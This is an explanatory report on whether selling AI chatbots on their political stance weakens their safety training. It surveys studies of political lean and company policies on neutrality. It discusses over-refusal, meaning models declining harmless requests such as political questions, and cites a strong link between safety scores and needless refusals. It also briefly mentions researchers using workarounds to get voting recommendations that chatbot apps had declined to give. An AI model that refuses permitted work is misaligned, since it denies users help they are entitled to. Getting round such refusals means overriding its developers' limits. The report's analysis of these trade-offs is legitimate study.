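# Political branding of AI chatbots and its effect on safety training

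## Political stance, safeguards and the claim that one erodes the other

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answer political questions for hundreds of millions of people, and some companies sell their chatbots partly on the politics of the answers. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok in 2023, promising a "rebellious streak". The conservative social media companies Gab and Truth Social run chatbots called Arya and Truth Search to counter what they regard as the liberal bias of the major chatbots. Larger developers tend to advertise balance. All of these companies practise political branding, which means selling a chatbot on its political stance, including a claim to neutrality. The question is whether competing on political stance pushes companies to weaken their safeguards, meaning the training, instructions, filters and testing that stop a chatbot from producing harmful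 output.

Suppose one user asks a chatbot whether abortion should be legal, and it sets out the arguments but declines to pick a side. Another user uploads a photograph of a classmate and asks for a sexual image of her, and the chatbot declines that too. The two refusals may be worded much alike, but they guard against different harms. If the chatbot had taken a side on abortion, the most serious complaint against the company would be that it had influenced its users' opinions, which matters when it has so many users. Making the image would have harmed the classmate directly. A company could let its chatbot take a side on abortion and still have it refuse to make the image. The dispute is about whether companies that advertise their frankness on political questions actually do refuse requests for such images.

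### Where refusals come from

Companies train a chatbot's political stance and safeguards into the model, or build them around it afterwards. The political scientist Joan Timoneda describes these stages in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), a study of how chatbots treat users with different political views.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across enormous collections of text. It picks up language, facts and many of the attitudes in that text. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a test of seven chatbots, traces part of the leftward lean of mainstream products to this stage, since much of the text comes from Reddit and Wikipedia. A pretrained model still needs further training to work as a chatbot. If asked for the capital of France, it may well continue with another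 question, such as what the capital of Germany is.

Instruction tuning teaches a model to respond to questions with answers by training it on prompts paired with good responses. Timoneda cites work in which about 13,000 pairs, or even 1,000, were enough for a model to follow instructions it had not been trained on. Small sets of examples can therefore have wide effects, which helps a company that wants a helpful assistant but makes it harder to change only a model's politics.

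Next, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, usually between four and nine, and people rank them from best to worst. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. It has made chatbots much less likely to produce the offensive answers common in older models. It has also taught them to flatter, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with their views. Safety tuning is the part of training that teaches a model which requests to decline and how to answer risky ones.

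Raters need written rules. OpenAI publishes its rules as a "Model Spec", and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its version a constitution. On politics, the people who write these rules must decide which questions have a right answer, which are matters of opinion, and whose opinions deserve to be heard, because no technical fact settles these choices.

The company can add more layers after training. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message, and may tell it how to handle elections or abortion. A classifier can block a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter can change or stop an answer before the user sees it. Companies disclose only part of this, so outsiders usually cannot tell which layer produced a given refusal. The Brookings researchers had this problem with Claude. Sonnet 4 regularly answered their political quiz questions,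 but Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, mostly declined despite repeated nudging. The researchers could infer that Anthropic had added safeguards, but could not tell which layer they were in.

### Political refusal, harm refusal and over-refusal

A political refusal is a reply that declines to answer a contested political question or to take a side on it. Refusal rates differ widely between companies' models. When Timoneda's scripted users asked about abortion, Google's Gemma model refused to take a position with almost all of them, while OpenAI's GPT readily took one. (Timoneda counts a reply that discusses the issue without taking a position as a refusal, which makes sense if the aim is to measure which users get an opinion from the model.) In the Brookings tests, Gemini declined every quiz question, while most of the other chatbots answered after one or two further prompts. But when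 the researchers asked for a rating of Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100, nearly all gave each party 50 or did not respond. Gab's chatbot gave the Democrats 20 and the Republicans 70.

A harm refusal is when a chatbot declines a request because the answer could injure someone or break the law. A request for bomb instructions is the usual example, and the request for the image of the classmate is another.

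Over-refusal is declining a harmless request. It happens because safety tuning relies partly on surface features, so a model may refuse a question about "killing" a frozen computer program. Some political refusals are over-refusals too. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), which used controversial and censored material, found that models including DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 refused political content that carried almost no malicious intent.

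On paper, a company can cut political refusals and keep harm refusals. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every rule a level of authority. Rules at the top level, "root", apply to everyone, and neither users nor businesses building on OpenAI's models can switch them off. They cover weapons, violence, privacy violations and similar harms. The ban on depicting non-consensual sex is one level down, at "system", where only OpenAI can make changes, and OpenAI adds in a comment that it draws "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes. Neutrality on moral and political questions is a much lower-level default that a user or business may override. If a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, for example, the model should do so. Under a guideline headed "No topic is off limits", the model should never avoid a subject merely because it is controversial.

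OpenAI made the same distinction in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which announced an earlier revision and said that the model should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb but should answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully and without an agenda. The distinction remains after the revision of October 2026. Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that the model may still take a side when a user asks for one and should otherwise be objective. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. However, he disliked that the stated purpose of the root rules now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on privacy and breaches of law.

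There is also an engineering reason to expect that one kind of refusal can change without the other, since much of what prevents harm operates outside the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers around the model. A system prompt's instructions about taxes, for example, do not affect a filter that scans images for nudity.

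The separation is less clean than the rulebook suggests, for two reasons.

Some requests are both political and harmful. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should write an argument that Stalin was a good leader but refuse to write a pamphlet recruiting for ISIS. It may write general persuasion for a candidate, but not a letter that plays on a particular neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) studies how to train a model to refuse manipulation, propaganda and targeted persuasion while still answering every other political question. The line is harder to draw for rules on hateful content. OpenAI places these rules at root level as protection against harm, but a company that sells itself as "non-woke" may regard some of them as the politics it promised to remove. Reasonable people disagree about where the line is, and a company can weaken a safeguard while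 sincerely believing that it has only removed a bias.

The other reason is that training does not reliably produce what a company's rulebook asks for. OpenAI concedes that its models do not fully match its rulebook and that training sometimes teaches things nobody intended. Refusals of harmful requests and needless refusals of harmless ones seem to rise together. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety scores and over-refusal rates across 32 leading systems (1 would mean identical rankings). The systems that refused dangerous requests most often were, with few exceptions, also the ones that refused innocent requests most often. This comparison between systems does not prove that a careful company must give up safety to get rid of needless refusals, but it does suggest that getting rid of them carelessly would make a model less safe. The outlook is somewhat better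 for political refusals. In *Refusal Steering* (2025), researchers could raise a model's political refusals largely without affecting its others, until they pushed for a complete ban on politics and the model began to refuse most ordinary requests as well.

### The case that political branding erodes safeguards

The argument that a political stance erodes safeguards starts with how companies advertise their chatbots. When xAI launched Grok, it told users that the chatbot would answer "spicy questions" that most other systems reject, as Fortune (2023) reported. xAI did not specify which questions, so the promise could cover blunt answers about immigration or anything that ChatGPT refuses. This vagueness is useful in marketing because each customer can assume the promise covers the refusal that annoyed them most. It also leaves the company without a principled way to decide what Grok should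 refuse.

Suppose a company has marketed its chatbot as uncensored, and the chatbot refuses a user's dangerous request. At an ordinary company this would be a minor irritation, but here it looks like a broken promise, and the user can post a screenshot of it. Users complain without separating political refusals from refusals of harmful requests, and the company has told them that refusals are what the other side does. Its staff could check whether each refusal protects anyone, but it is far easier to reduce refusals across the board. If the correlation in *Blind Refusal* is any guide, refusals of harmful requests will then fall along with the needless ones. Safety staff are also in an awkward position, since every new filter they propose conflicts with the brand.

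Competition spreads the problem to other companies. If users drift toward the chatbot that refuses least, its stricter rivals lose business. At least one rival, OpenAI, has put a version of this belief in writing. It explained that it gives businesses wide freedom to set their own rules partly because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market". OpenAI was referring to businesses that build on its models, and they cannot override its root rules. But its statement rests on the same premise as the argument about competition, that users turn away from restrictive products.

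### The case that it does not

The opposite view is that AI companies have a commercial motive for safeguards, which grows with the size of the market. A company that wants hundreds of millions of users, including businesses, needs a chatbot that does not embarrass them. OpenAI lists among its goals keeping its "license to operate" by protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. On this view, a chatbot that will make sexual images of real people may lose far more customers than it attracts, so even a company with a political brand has a strong reason to prevent such scandals. xAI seems to have seen no conflict at first. According to CryptoSlate, its launch announcement promised both spicy answers and work on "reliable safeguards" against "catastrophic forms of malicious use". Grok's record since then is the obvious evidence for judging whether the two promises were compatible.

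Defenders of political variety go further and say that it is harmless or even beneficial. They argue that perfect neutrality is out of reach, as Brookings concedes, so every chatbot has some political lean (a systematic tilt of its answers toward one side), and users can allow for a lean more easily when the company declares it than when the company denies it. Refusing to discuss a polarizing topic does not avoid the problem, since OpenAI's own rules describe such a refusal as "itself a form of agenda". In their view, if chatbots have been lecturing conservative users instead of answering them, a competitor that answers without lecturing has fixed a defect.

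Brookings draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise, arguing that partisan chatbots would further polarize an already divided public. That may well be right, but polarization is a separate problem from weakened safeguards. A country could split into users of left-wing and right-wing chatbots even if every one of those chatbots refused to help anyone build a bomb.

The disagreement is therefore factual. It depends on whether a company can market its chatbot as politically frank and still maintain safeguards against harm, and on whether users reward or punish a company that drops those safeguards. Formal models of competition can show the conditions under which each outcome follows, but someone still has to check which conditions hold.

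### Three tests for a race to the bottom

In a race to the bottom, each company weakens its safeguards to gain or keep users, until all of them have weaker safeguards than they would jointly choose. Suppose two companies would both prefer to sell chatbots that refuse to make sexual images of real people. If either can win users by dropping the refusal, and each expects the other to drop it, both may do so. They then have about as many users as before, and products that neither wanted to sell. If both companies instead drop a rule against discussing abortion that neither thought worth having, their chatbots refuse less, but this isn't a race to the bottom because the companies would have jointly chosen to drop the rule.

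For political branding to start such a race, three things must be true.

1. The branded company weakens its safeguards against harm, and does so because of its brand. A weak safeguard at a politically branded company is not enough, since haste, a small safety staff or the owner's personal taste could produce the same result. Better evidence would be a company that defends the weakening in the language of its brand, or a political change to a model that damages its harm refusals as a side effect.

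2. The company gains users by weakening them. Users who come for conservative answers, and who would have stayed with a strict image filter in place, do not count. They are paying for the politics, and the company could have kept them safely.

3. Rivals follow, by loosening their own safeguards against harm in order to compete. A rival that merely becomes more willing to discuss abortion has not followed in this sense.

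If only the first test is met, there is one bad product, which is a matter for regulators and the people it harms. If the first two are met but rivals don't change their products, the market has a permissive segment, perhaps a profitable one, but most users remain outside it. The following sections take the tests in turn. All three assume that chatbots differ enough politically for a company to use the difference as a selling point, so that assumption is examined first.

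## How political lean is measured and what the tests find

Researchers infer a chatbot's political lean from its answers. The four main methods are to give the chatbot a fixed questionnaire, to ask it open questions and have people score the answers, to have another AI model score them, and to force the chatbot to choose between candidates or votes. The results can differ a great deal. In June 2026 a Washington Post reporter scored six models and found OpenAI's the most left-leaning. That summer, Swedish researchers tested another OpenAI model by a different method and found it the most neutral of their six.

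### Fixed questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". For each one, respondents choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places them on two scales, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. Researchers who give the quiz to a chatbot assume that it has settled opinions, as a person might, and that these opinions shape its answers to ordinary users.

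In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested those assumptions. Of the 12 earlier studies they found that had given the quiz to language models, 10 had used prompts designed to make the model pick one of the four options. Without such prompts, four of the ten models they tested never picked an option, and even the model that did so most often gave no pick about a quarter of the time. They then read 100 of the replies that picked no option. Of these, 95% included a statement that the model could not express an opinion and 63% gave arguments for both sides, but only 6% were refusals to answer. Forcing a choice can therefore replace the balanced answer a user would have received with a pick the user might never have seen.

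Small changes in wording also shifted the results. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each proposition, its economic score went from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4 (negative scores mean left and libertarian, respectively). That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. On 23 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another. Still, both models in this experiment stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. The quiz seems to show the direction of a model's lean fairly well but measure its size poorly.

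The quiz has faults even when people take it. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, point out that its makers have published little about how they developed or pretested it, and that it includes irrelevant items such as "Astrology accurately explains many things". They compared it with questions from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. They also wrote a politically reversed version of each statement to detect models that agree with any statement they are given.

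They score a model's answers to left-wing statements by subtracting the share that disagree from the share that agree. They score the right-wing statements the same way, then subtract the left score from the right score and halve the result. For example, a model that agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 10% has a left score of 0.6. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 40%, its right score is −0.1, and its overall score is (−0.1 − 0.6) / 2, or −0.35. The scale runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and a model that agrees with every statement scores zero.

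Faulborn and colleagues collected 88,110 answers from 11 models, using 30 prompt variants for each statement. The Political Compass exaggerated the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5, and scores often changed with the prompt. But instruction-tuned models generally leaned further left than models without that tuning. Some of the lean therefore probably comes from the training stages after pretraining, which companies control more closely than the pretraining text.

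Researchers still use these quizzes because they are cheap to run and easy to repeat. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues plotted 26 models on the Political Compass in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026). David Rozado, whose earlier quiz results many later studies build on, warned in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) that forced answers do not reflect how people typically use chatbots. In a later update, Rozado ran newer models through four quizzes and again found them left of centre, with Grok-3 closest to the middle.

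The Brookings researchers gave their seven chatbots both the Political Compass and a shorter quiz from the Pew Research Center, which sorts Americans into types ranging from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". They asked every question three times, each in a new chat, and kept the most frequent answer. On the Political Compass, Grok had moved clearly to the right since Rozado's tests in 2024, but the Pew quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal". That quiz has only 16 questions, so a few answers can change the type, and Brookings treats both quizzes as imperfect measures.

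### Open questions scored by people

Another approach is to ask the model questions a user might ask, let it answer in its own words, and have people judge the answers. This spares researchers from deciding what counts as left or right, but it makes the judges' idea of neutrality the standard.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the main study of this kind in 2025. They asked 24 models from eight companies about 30 contentious topics, including school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans then compared the answers side by side, without seeing the models' names, and made 180,126 comparisons in total. For each pair, they chose the more biased answer, or said that both or neither was biased, and then gave the direction of any bias.

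Harrison (2025) reported in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that raters saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. When the researchers pooled each company's models, OpenAI's had the strongest perceived lean, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. The raters' scores for Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

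Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that raters gave OpenAI's o3 an average score of −0.17, where negative means toward the Democrats. They saw it as leaning Democratic on 27 topics and neutral on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and raters saw it as neutral on 21 topics, leaning Democratic on six and leaning Republican on three.

For example, raters saw a left lean in an Alibaba model's answer to the death penalty question. The model argued for abolition because "human life is always valuable", and did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter murder. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, the models began to give both sides and use words such as "complex" and "balance". Raters then saw less of a lean, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. A single added instruction reduced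 the perceived lean, so some of it comes from how companies choose to set up their models.

The method's weakness is that a true answer can look biased. Hall concedes this, and the team chose topics that depend on competing values partly to limit the problem. The ratings also reflect the views of one country at one time, so an answer on health care that Americans rate as left-wing might seem unremarkable in Sweden. Republicans saw a stronger lean than Democrats did, so a different mix of raters would have produced different scores.

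In Hall's later essay, *AI's Political Architecture*, users judged Grok the most left-leaning model, rather than one of OpenAI's. The two rankings probably differ because they cover different models. The May 2025 results pooled all of a company's models, including older ones, while the later run covered the major models released by late summer, and xAI had released a new version of Grok in July. xAI was already second in May, so a modest change at either company could have reversed the order. The result is still odd given a New York Times analysis, cited by Brookings, in which the July version of Grok answered more than half of the questions further to the right than the May version had. The Times used its own questions, and the shift was largest on government and the economy, so Grok may have moved right on those subjects while still sounding left-wing to raters on others.

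The Washington Post used the same set of questions for its test in June 2026. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, asked each model to answer in no more than 30 words and marked whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. As a check, the Post asked every question five times and had a small OpenAI model sort the answers; its labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* lists the shares of answers by political lean, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives most of the model versions.

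| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Google and OpenAI told the Post that they could not reproduce its findings. Anthropic objected that the test was unlike normal use, in which Claude has more room for context. The thirty-word limit cannot explain the differences between models, because it applied to all of them and Gemini still presented both sides nearly every time. It does, however, leave very little space for a fair account of the electoral college.

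The test also has only about 30 questions, so each answer is worth roughly three percentage points, and Grok's left-leaning answers outnumber its right-leaning ones by about two. This is weak evidence for the claim that even Grok leans left. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to dismiss for this reason.

Members of the public rated DeepSeek almost neutral in 2025, but the Post found it heavily left-leaning a year later. The Post tested a newer model, got shorter answers and scored them differently. Westwood and his colleagues had asked people whether an answer seemed biased, while the Post recorded which sides appeared in it. Under the Post's method, a mild sentence in favour of a popular left-wing policy scored the same as a forceful one.

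The Decoder objects to the sorting itself. It argues that right-leaning positions on some of the topics conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, and that a model that supplied them for balance would be treating facts as opinions. Strict balance can lead to answers like Gemini's. It was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer other countries for their resources.

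### Open questions scored by models

Panels of people are expensive, so many researchers have a model score the answers. This lets them grade more than a hundred thousand answers, but they have to trust the model to recognise political lean as people do. Westwood and his colleagues found that models could write more neutrally when told to, but their ratings of other answers frequently differed from those of human raters. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own bias tests have the same problem because, as Hall complains, the companies' models do the grading.

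Faulborn and colleagues found an off-the-shelf classifier unsatisfactory, so they trained it on 1,320 answers they had labelled by hand. They then discarded the roughly one-third of the data for which its confidence was lowest. On a separate set of hand-labelled answers, the classifier scored 0.93 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure.

The largest recent test of this kind comes from Sweden, which held a parliamentary election in September 2026. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) asked models for essays, speeches, press releases and social media captions rather than opinions, reasoning that voters mostly use chatbots to get something written. They combined each of 107 policy propositions, 97 from Swedish voting-advice quizzes and 10 of their own, with 77 writing tasks and three framings (neutral, for and against). Six models produced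 148,302 responses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the responses from "only pro" to "only con", and the researchers converted these labels to scores from +2 to −2. They have not yet finished checking Gemini's labels against human coders, so the exact figures are provisional.

OpenAI's model usually wrote balanced text when the framing was neutral. At least half of its answers were balanced on 77 of the 107 propositions, compared with nine propositions for Grok. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral closely resembled one another. Grok differed from the other models mainly on migration, crime and gender. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.2, while the other five averaged about zero. Grok opposed a third legal gender (−0.46, compared with +0.83 for the others) and came close to full support for repealing Sweden's gender recognition law (+1.92,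 compared with +0.79). It took the conservative side on both gender proposals, whereas a model that merely agreed with every prompt would have supported both.

The scores should be read with caution because the neutral prompts were not entirely neutral. One asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites the model to argue in favour. No model opposed any proposition in most of its answers. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.63 on imprisoning children, but this is little evidence of a lean towards that policy. The differences between models are more reliable because every model received the same wording.

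Bruinsma and colleagues also measured each model's distance from Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, although Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the gaps between parties was statistically significant. The scoring makes clear gaps hard to find because it places every party at 1 or 2 points for or against each proposition, never at zero. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text would therefore be at least one point from every party on every issue and would appear closest to whichever party held the mildest positions. For a model that mostly writes balanced text, being closest to the Social Democrats is therefore little evidence of political lean.

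A comparable American study cited by Bruinsma and colleagues found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. In Denmark, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues ran several popular models through a candidate quiz from the 2022 general election and found them centrist or left of centre, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). When asked whom to vote for, the models also tended to favour certain parties. The lean therefore appears on questions from outside the United States too, though its apparent size depends on where a country's parties stand.

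### Forced choices

Researchers can also make a model vote in an election. Its votes are easy to count and compare with how people vote, but they don't show how strongly the model prefers one side. A model with a slight but consistent preference for Democratic policies could pick the Democrat in nearly every race, just as a committed partisan would.

The most widely reported example came out two weeks before the November 2026 US midterms. Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, told OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides". GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's report. The two models agreed in fewer than one race in ten. Local opinion made only a limited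 difference. GPT still chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

The percentages leave out refusals. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, found in the published data that each model gave 1,437 responses, three for each of 479 races. GPT declined to choose 313 times and Grok 375 times, even though the prompt told them not to evade. With refusals included, GPT picked the Democrat in about 75% of responses and Grok picked the Republican in about 66%, which is still a stark contrast.

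Both models could search the web. GPT tended to look up health care and abortion, and relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Grok looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy. Its search results included posts from X in 41% of answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%.

When Parikh turned search off for 30 races and supplied the candidates' names, GPT still picked the Democrat in 24. Grok refused in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. A larger run, which covered 479 races three times each, gave similar results. Grok refused all three times in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds.

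That is a reasonable reading of GPT's results, but the evidence on Grok is less clear. As 林 notes, the larger run changed two things: it removed search and listed the candidates with their parties. Every request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens of text that the researchers had not written and could not see. This text may include instructions about politics or about which sources to trust, or it may be routine. If it shapes the searches, Grok's Republican picks could come from a system prompt that xAI can quickly rewrite.

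OpenAI replied that Convovo had tested an API, the interface developers use to build a model into their own products, with a prompt that demanded a recommendation. It said this "doesn't reflect the experience people have when they ask ChatGPT questions". The consumer apps add instructions, tools and memory of earlier chats. When the researchers put the same question to the ChatGPT and Grok apps, both declined to answer. Parikh later used simple workarounds to get recommendations from the apps, and these largely matched the earlier picks.

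Independent evidence supports OpenAI on the narrow point of outright voting recommendations. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races ask ChatGPT questions from their own accounts in the last days before the vote. Two AI judges reviewed 576 answers to requests for voting advice and found only two outright recommendations. However, McQue reported during the same week that chatbots were recommending candidates (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026).

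An answer can also favour a party without recommending a candidate. One Princeton participant asked whom to support in Ohio's Senate race and named prescription drug costs as the main concern. With memory off, the AI judges rated ChatGPT's reply −1.5 on a scale from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3. The refusals in the apps therefore show that OpenAI and xAI have restricted one kind of answer, but not how the apps handle other political questions. Convovo's results apply directly to products that developers build on these models, although they are only indirect evidence about ChatGPT or the Grok app.

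The same models can seem moderate or left-wing depending on the comparison group. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, told 31 models to pretend to be members of Congress, Supreme Court justices or ordinary voters, and to decide the same bills, cases and survey questions as their real counterparts. On the main divide between the parties in Congress, the models came out in the middle. On a separate scale for civil rights and social justice, the median model was more liberal than 86% of Democratic members. Compared with ordinary voters, the models looked much closer to the Democrats.

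Aldahoul and colleagues also found that a model with a moderate average can still take extreme positions on individual subjects. It might be more liberal than strong Democrats on one subject and more conservative than strong Republicans on another, and the two would partly cancel out. The role-play adds some doubt, because a model told to pretend to be a member of Congress may be predicting how a typical member would vote.

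### Whether chatbots sold as conservative are conservative

Gab says it built Arya "with Christian values and conservative principles", and Arya's results on the Brookings quizzes seemed to match that description. It came out as a "faith and flag conservative", the category furthest to the right in Pew's quiz, and was the most conservative of the seven chatbots on both scales of the Political Compass. Its answers to 42.5% of the questions varied between repeats, and it sometimes garbled the options into strings such as "agreeStrongly". But when the Post asked open questions, half of Arya's answers gave only left-leaning arguments and about one in 30 gave only right-leaning ones.

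Both results may be accurate. Agreeing with a conservative slogan is easier than writing a conservative argument, and Gab's training may have taught Arya to do the first better than the second. Brookings also used Gab's paid chatbot, while the Post reached the model through a developer interface and supplied the Post's own instructions. The Post may therefore have tested Arya without Gab's system prompt, which could account for some of the chatbot's conservatism. Under either explanation, Arya's conservatism seems shallow, since changing the task or setting removes much of it.

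Truth Social's chatbot, Truth Search, runs on Perplexity, a general-purpose AI search engine, and Brookings found little sign that anyone had changed the model's politics. Truth Social seems to have changed the sources instead. The chatbot cited the same few conservative outlets for every question, often using articles that had little to do with the subject. Its answers still placed it on the liberal side of both Political Compass scales and in Pew's "outsider left" group.

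Grok is harder to classify. In the Post's test, it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but slightly more of its answers leaned left than right. Its conservatism is concentrated in a few subjects. The Decoder notes that Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights, which matches Musk's public position, and suspects deliberate intervention. In an earlier case, in July 2025, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization, and Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it by morning. The next day, a new version answered the same question with low birth rates. If xAI adjusts Grok one subject at a time, a test's result will depend heavily on which subjects it includes. This would help explain why one study found Grok to be the most left-leaning model and another found it reliably Republican.

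Most of these tests measure a chatbot's distance from an assumed political centre. A customer choosing between products cares more about how a chatbot compares with its rivals, and the 2026 results agree more on that. Grok was to the right of the other mainstream models in the Post's test, in Sweden and in Convovo's races. Gemini stood out in the Post's test for giving both sides, which is a selling point for anyone who wants a neutral chatbot. These differences are large enough for companies to advertise. But a chatbot's political label is a poor guide to its answers. For example, Truth Search's answers to questions about taxes don't always match its label.

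## What companies promise about politics, and what the US government buys

xAI and Gab advertise their chatbots as politically different from the rest of the market, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta promise political balance. These promises have mattered for government sales since July 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral.

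### Grok and Arya

In early 2026 xAI released a test version of Grok 4.20, which a spokesperson called "the only non-woke AI in existence". The spokesperson promised "unfiltered, evidence-based answers" and complained that a "woke mind virus" had lobotomized every other major model (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*).

Musk backed this up with screenshots. Asked whether America is on stolen land, Grok said no, ChatGPT and Claude ultimately said yes, and Gemini called the matter complex. Musk praised Grok as the only AI that "doesn't equivocate". Another social media post showed the chatbots' answers on whether Trump was right to authorize a strike on Iran. Grok said yes, ChatGPT said no, and Claude and Gemini said the question was too nuanced for a one-word answer.

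ChatGPT gave a clear answer in both cases and disagreed with Grok. xAI markets Grok as accurate, but these examples mostly advertise its opinions. Whether a military strike was right depends on values as well as facts, so a one-word yes shows customers which side the chatbot takes but very little about how well it pursues the truth.

Gab is more open about its politics and presents its chatbot, Arya, as Christian and conservative. That makes its promise easier to check than xAI's. A customer has a clear complaint if Arya argues only the liberal side, as it did on half of the Washington Post's questions. But if a customer objects to one of Grok's opinions, xAI can always reply that the opinion is true.

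### The companies that promise balance

Meta's announcement of Llama 4 in April 2025 is the clearest case of a company presenting fewer political refusals as a gain in neutrality. Meta wrote that leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics because of the kinds of text available on the internet. It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on such topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. It also said Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 did, and about as often as Grok.

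The drop in refusals doesn't show that Llama 4 became more neutral, because a model could answer every question and lean the same way each time. Meta also reported a more relevant figure, that Llama 4's refusals treated the two sides of an issue unequally in under 1% of cases.

Google has made fewer claims of this kind. In describing its approach to Gemini, it says the app should offer a range of views when users ask for an opinion without giving their own.

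OpenAI's goal, stated in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), is that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction." The October 2026 revision of its Model Spec retired most of the detailed guidance on style but kept objectivity among the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The model should not infer that a user wants a particular perspective merely because it thinks they would like to hear it. If a user has spent an hour complaining about taxes, for example, the model should still give a balanced answer about the next budget unless the user asks for something else. Mowshowitz explains that OpenAI also has weaker rules, called "guidelines," which the model can set aside because of context alone.

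Anthropic tries to make Claude politically even-handed in two ways. It rewards answers during training that reflect a chosen set of traits, including even-handedness, and it adds instructions to the system prompt for its own app. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* (Roytburg, 2025) lists some of these instructions. Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should use neutral terms, and should be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing a view so well that the people who hold it would accept the description. Businesses that build products on Claude write their own system prompts, so their customers get the trained model without Anthropic's extra instructions.

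xAI and these companies disagree about what bias is. When a chatbot declines to say whether the strike on Iran was right, Musk regards the answer as evasive, and OpenAI's rules treat it as the correct default. OpenAI would count Grok's answer as a fault if Grok presented it as its own opinion. No test can settle which company is less biased until someone chooses between these definitions, and each company's own test uses the definition it prefers.

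### OpenAI's test

OpenAI published its test in October 2025. The test has five questions on each of 100 topics, which were drawn from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural disputes. One question is neutral, two lean mildly left or right, and two are emotionally charged. The charged liberal question about the border asks why the country pays for "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum. The charged conservative one describes an invasion and asks why the military isn't stopping it.

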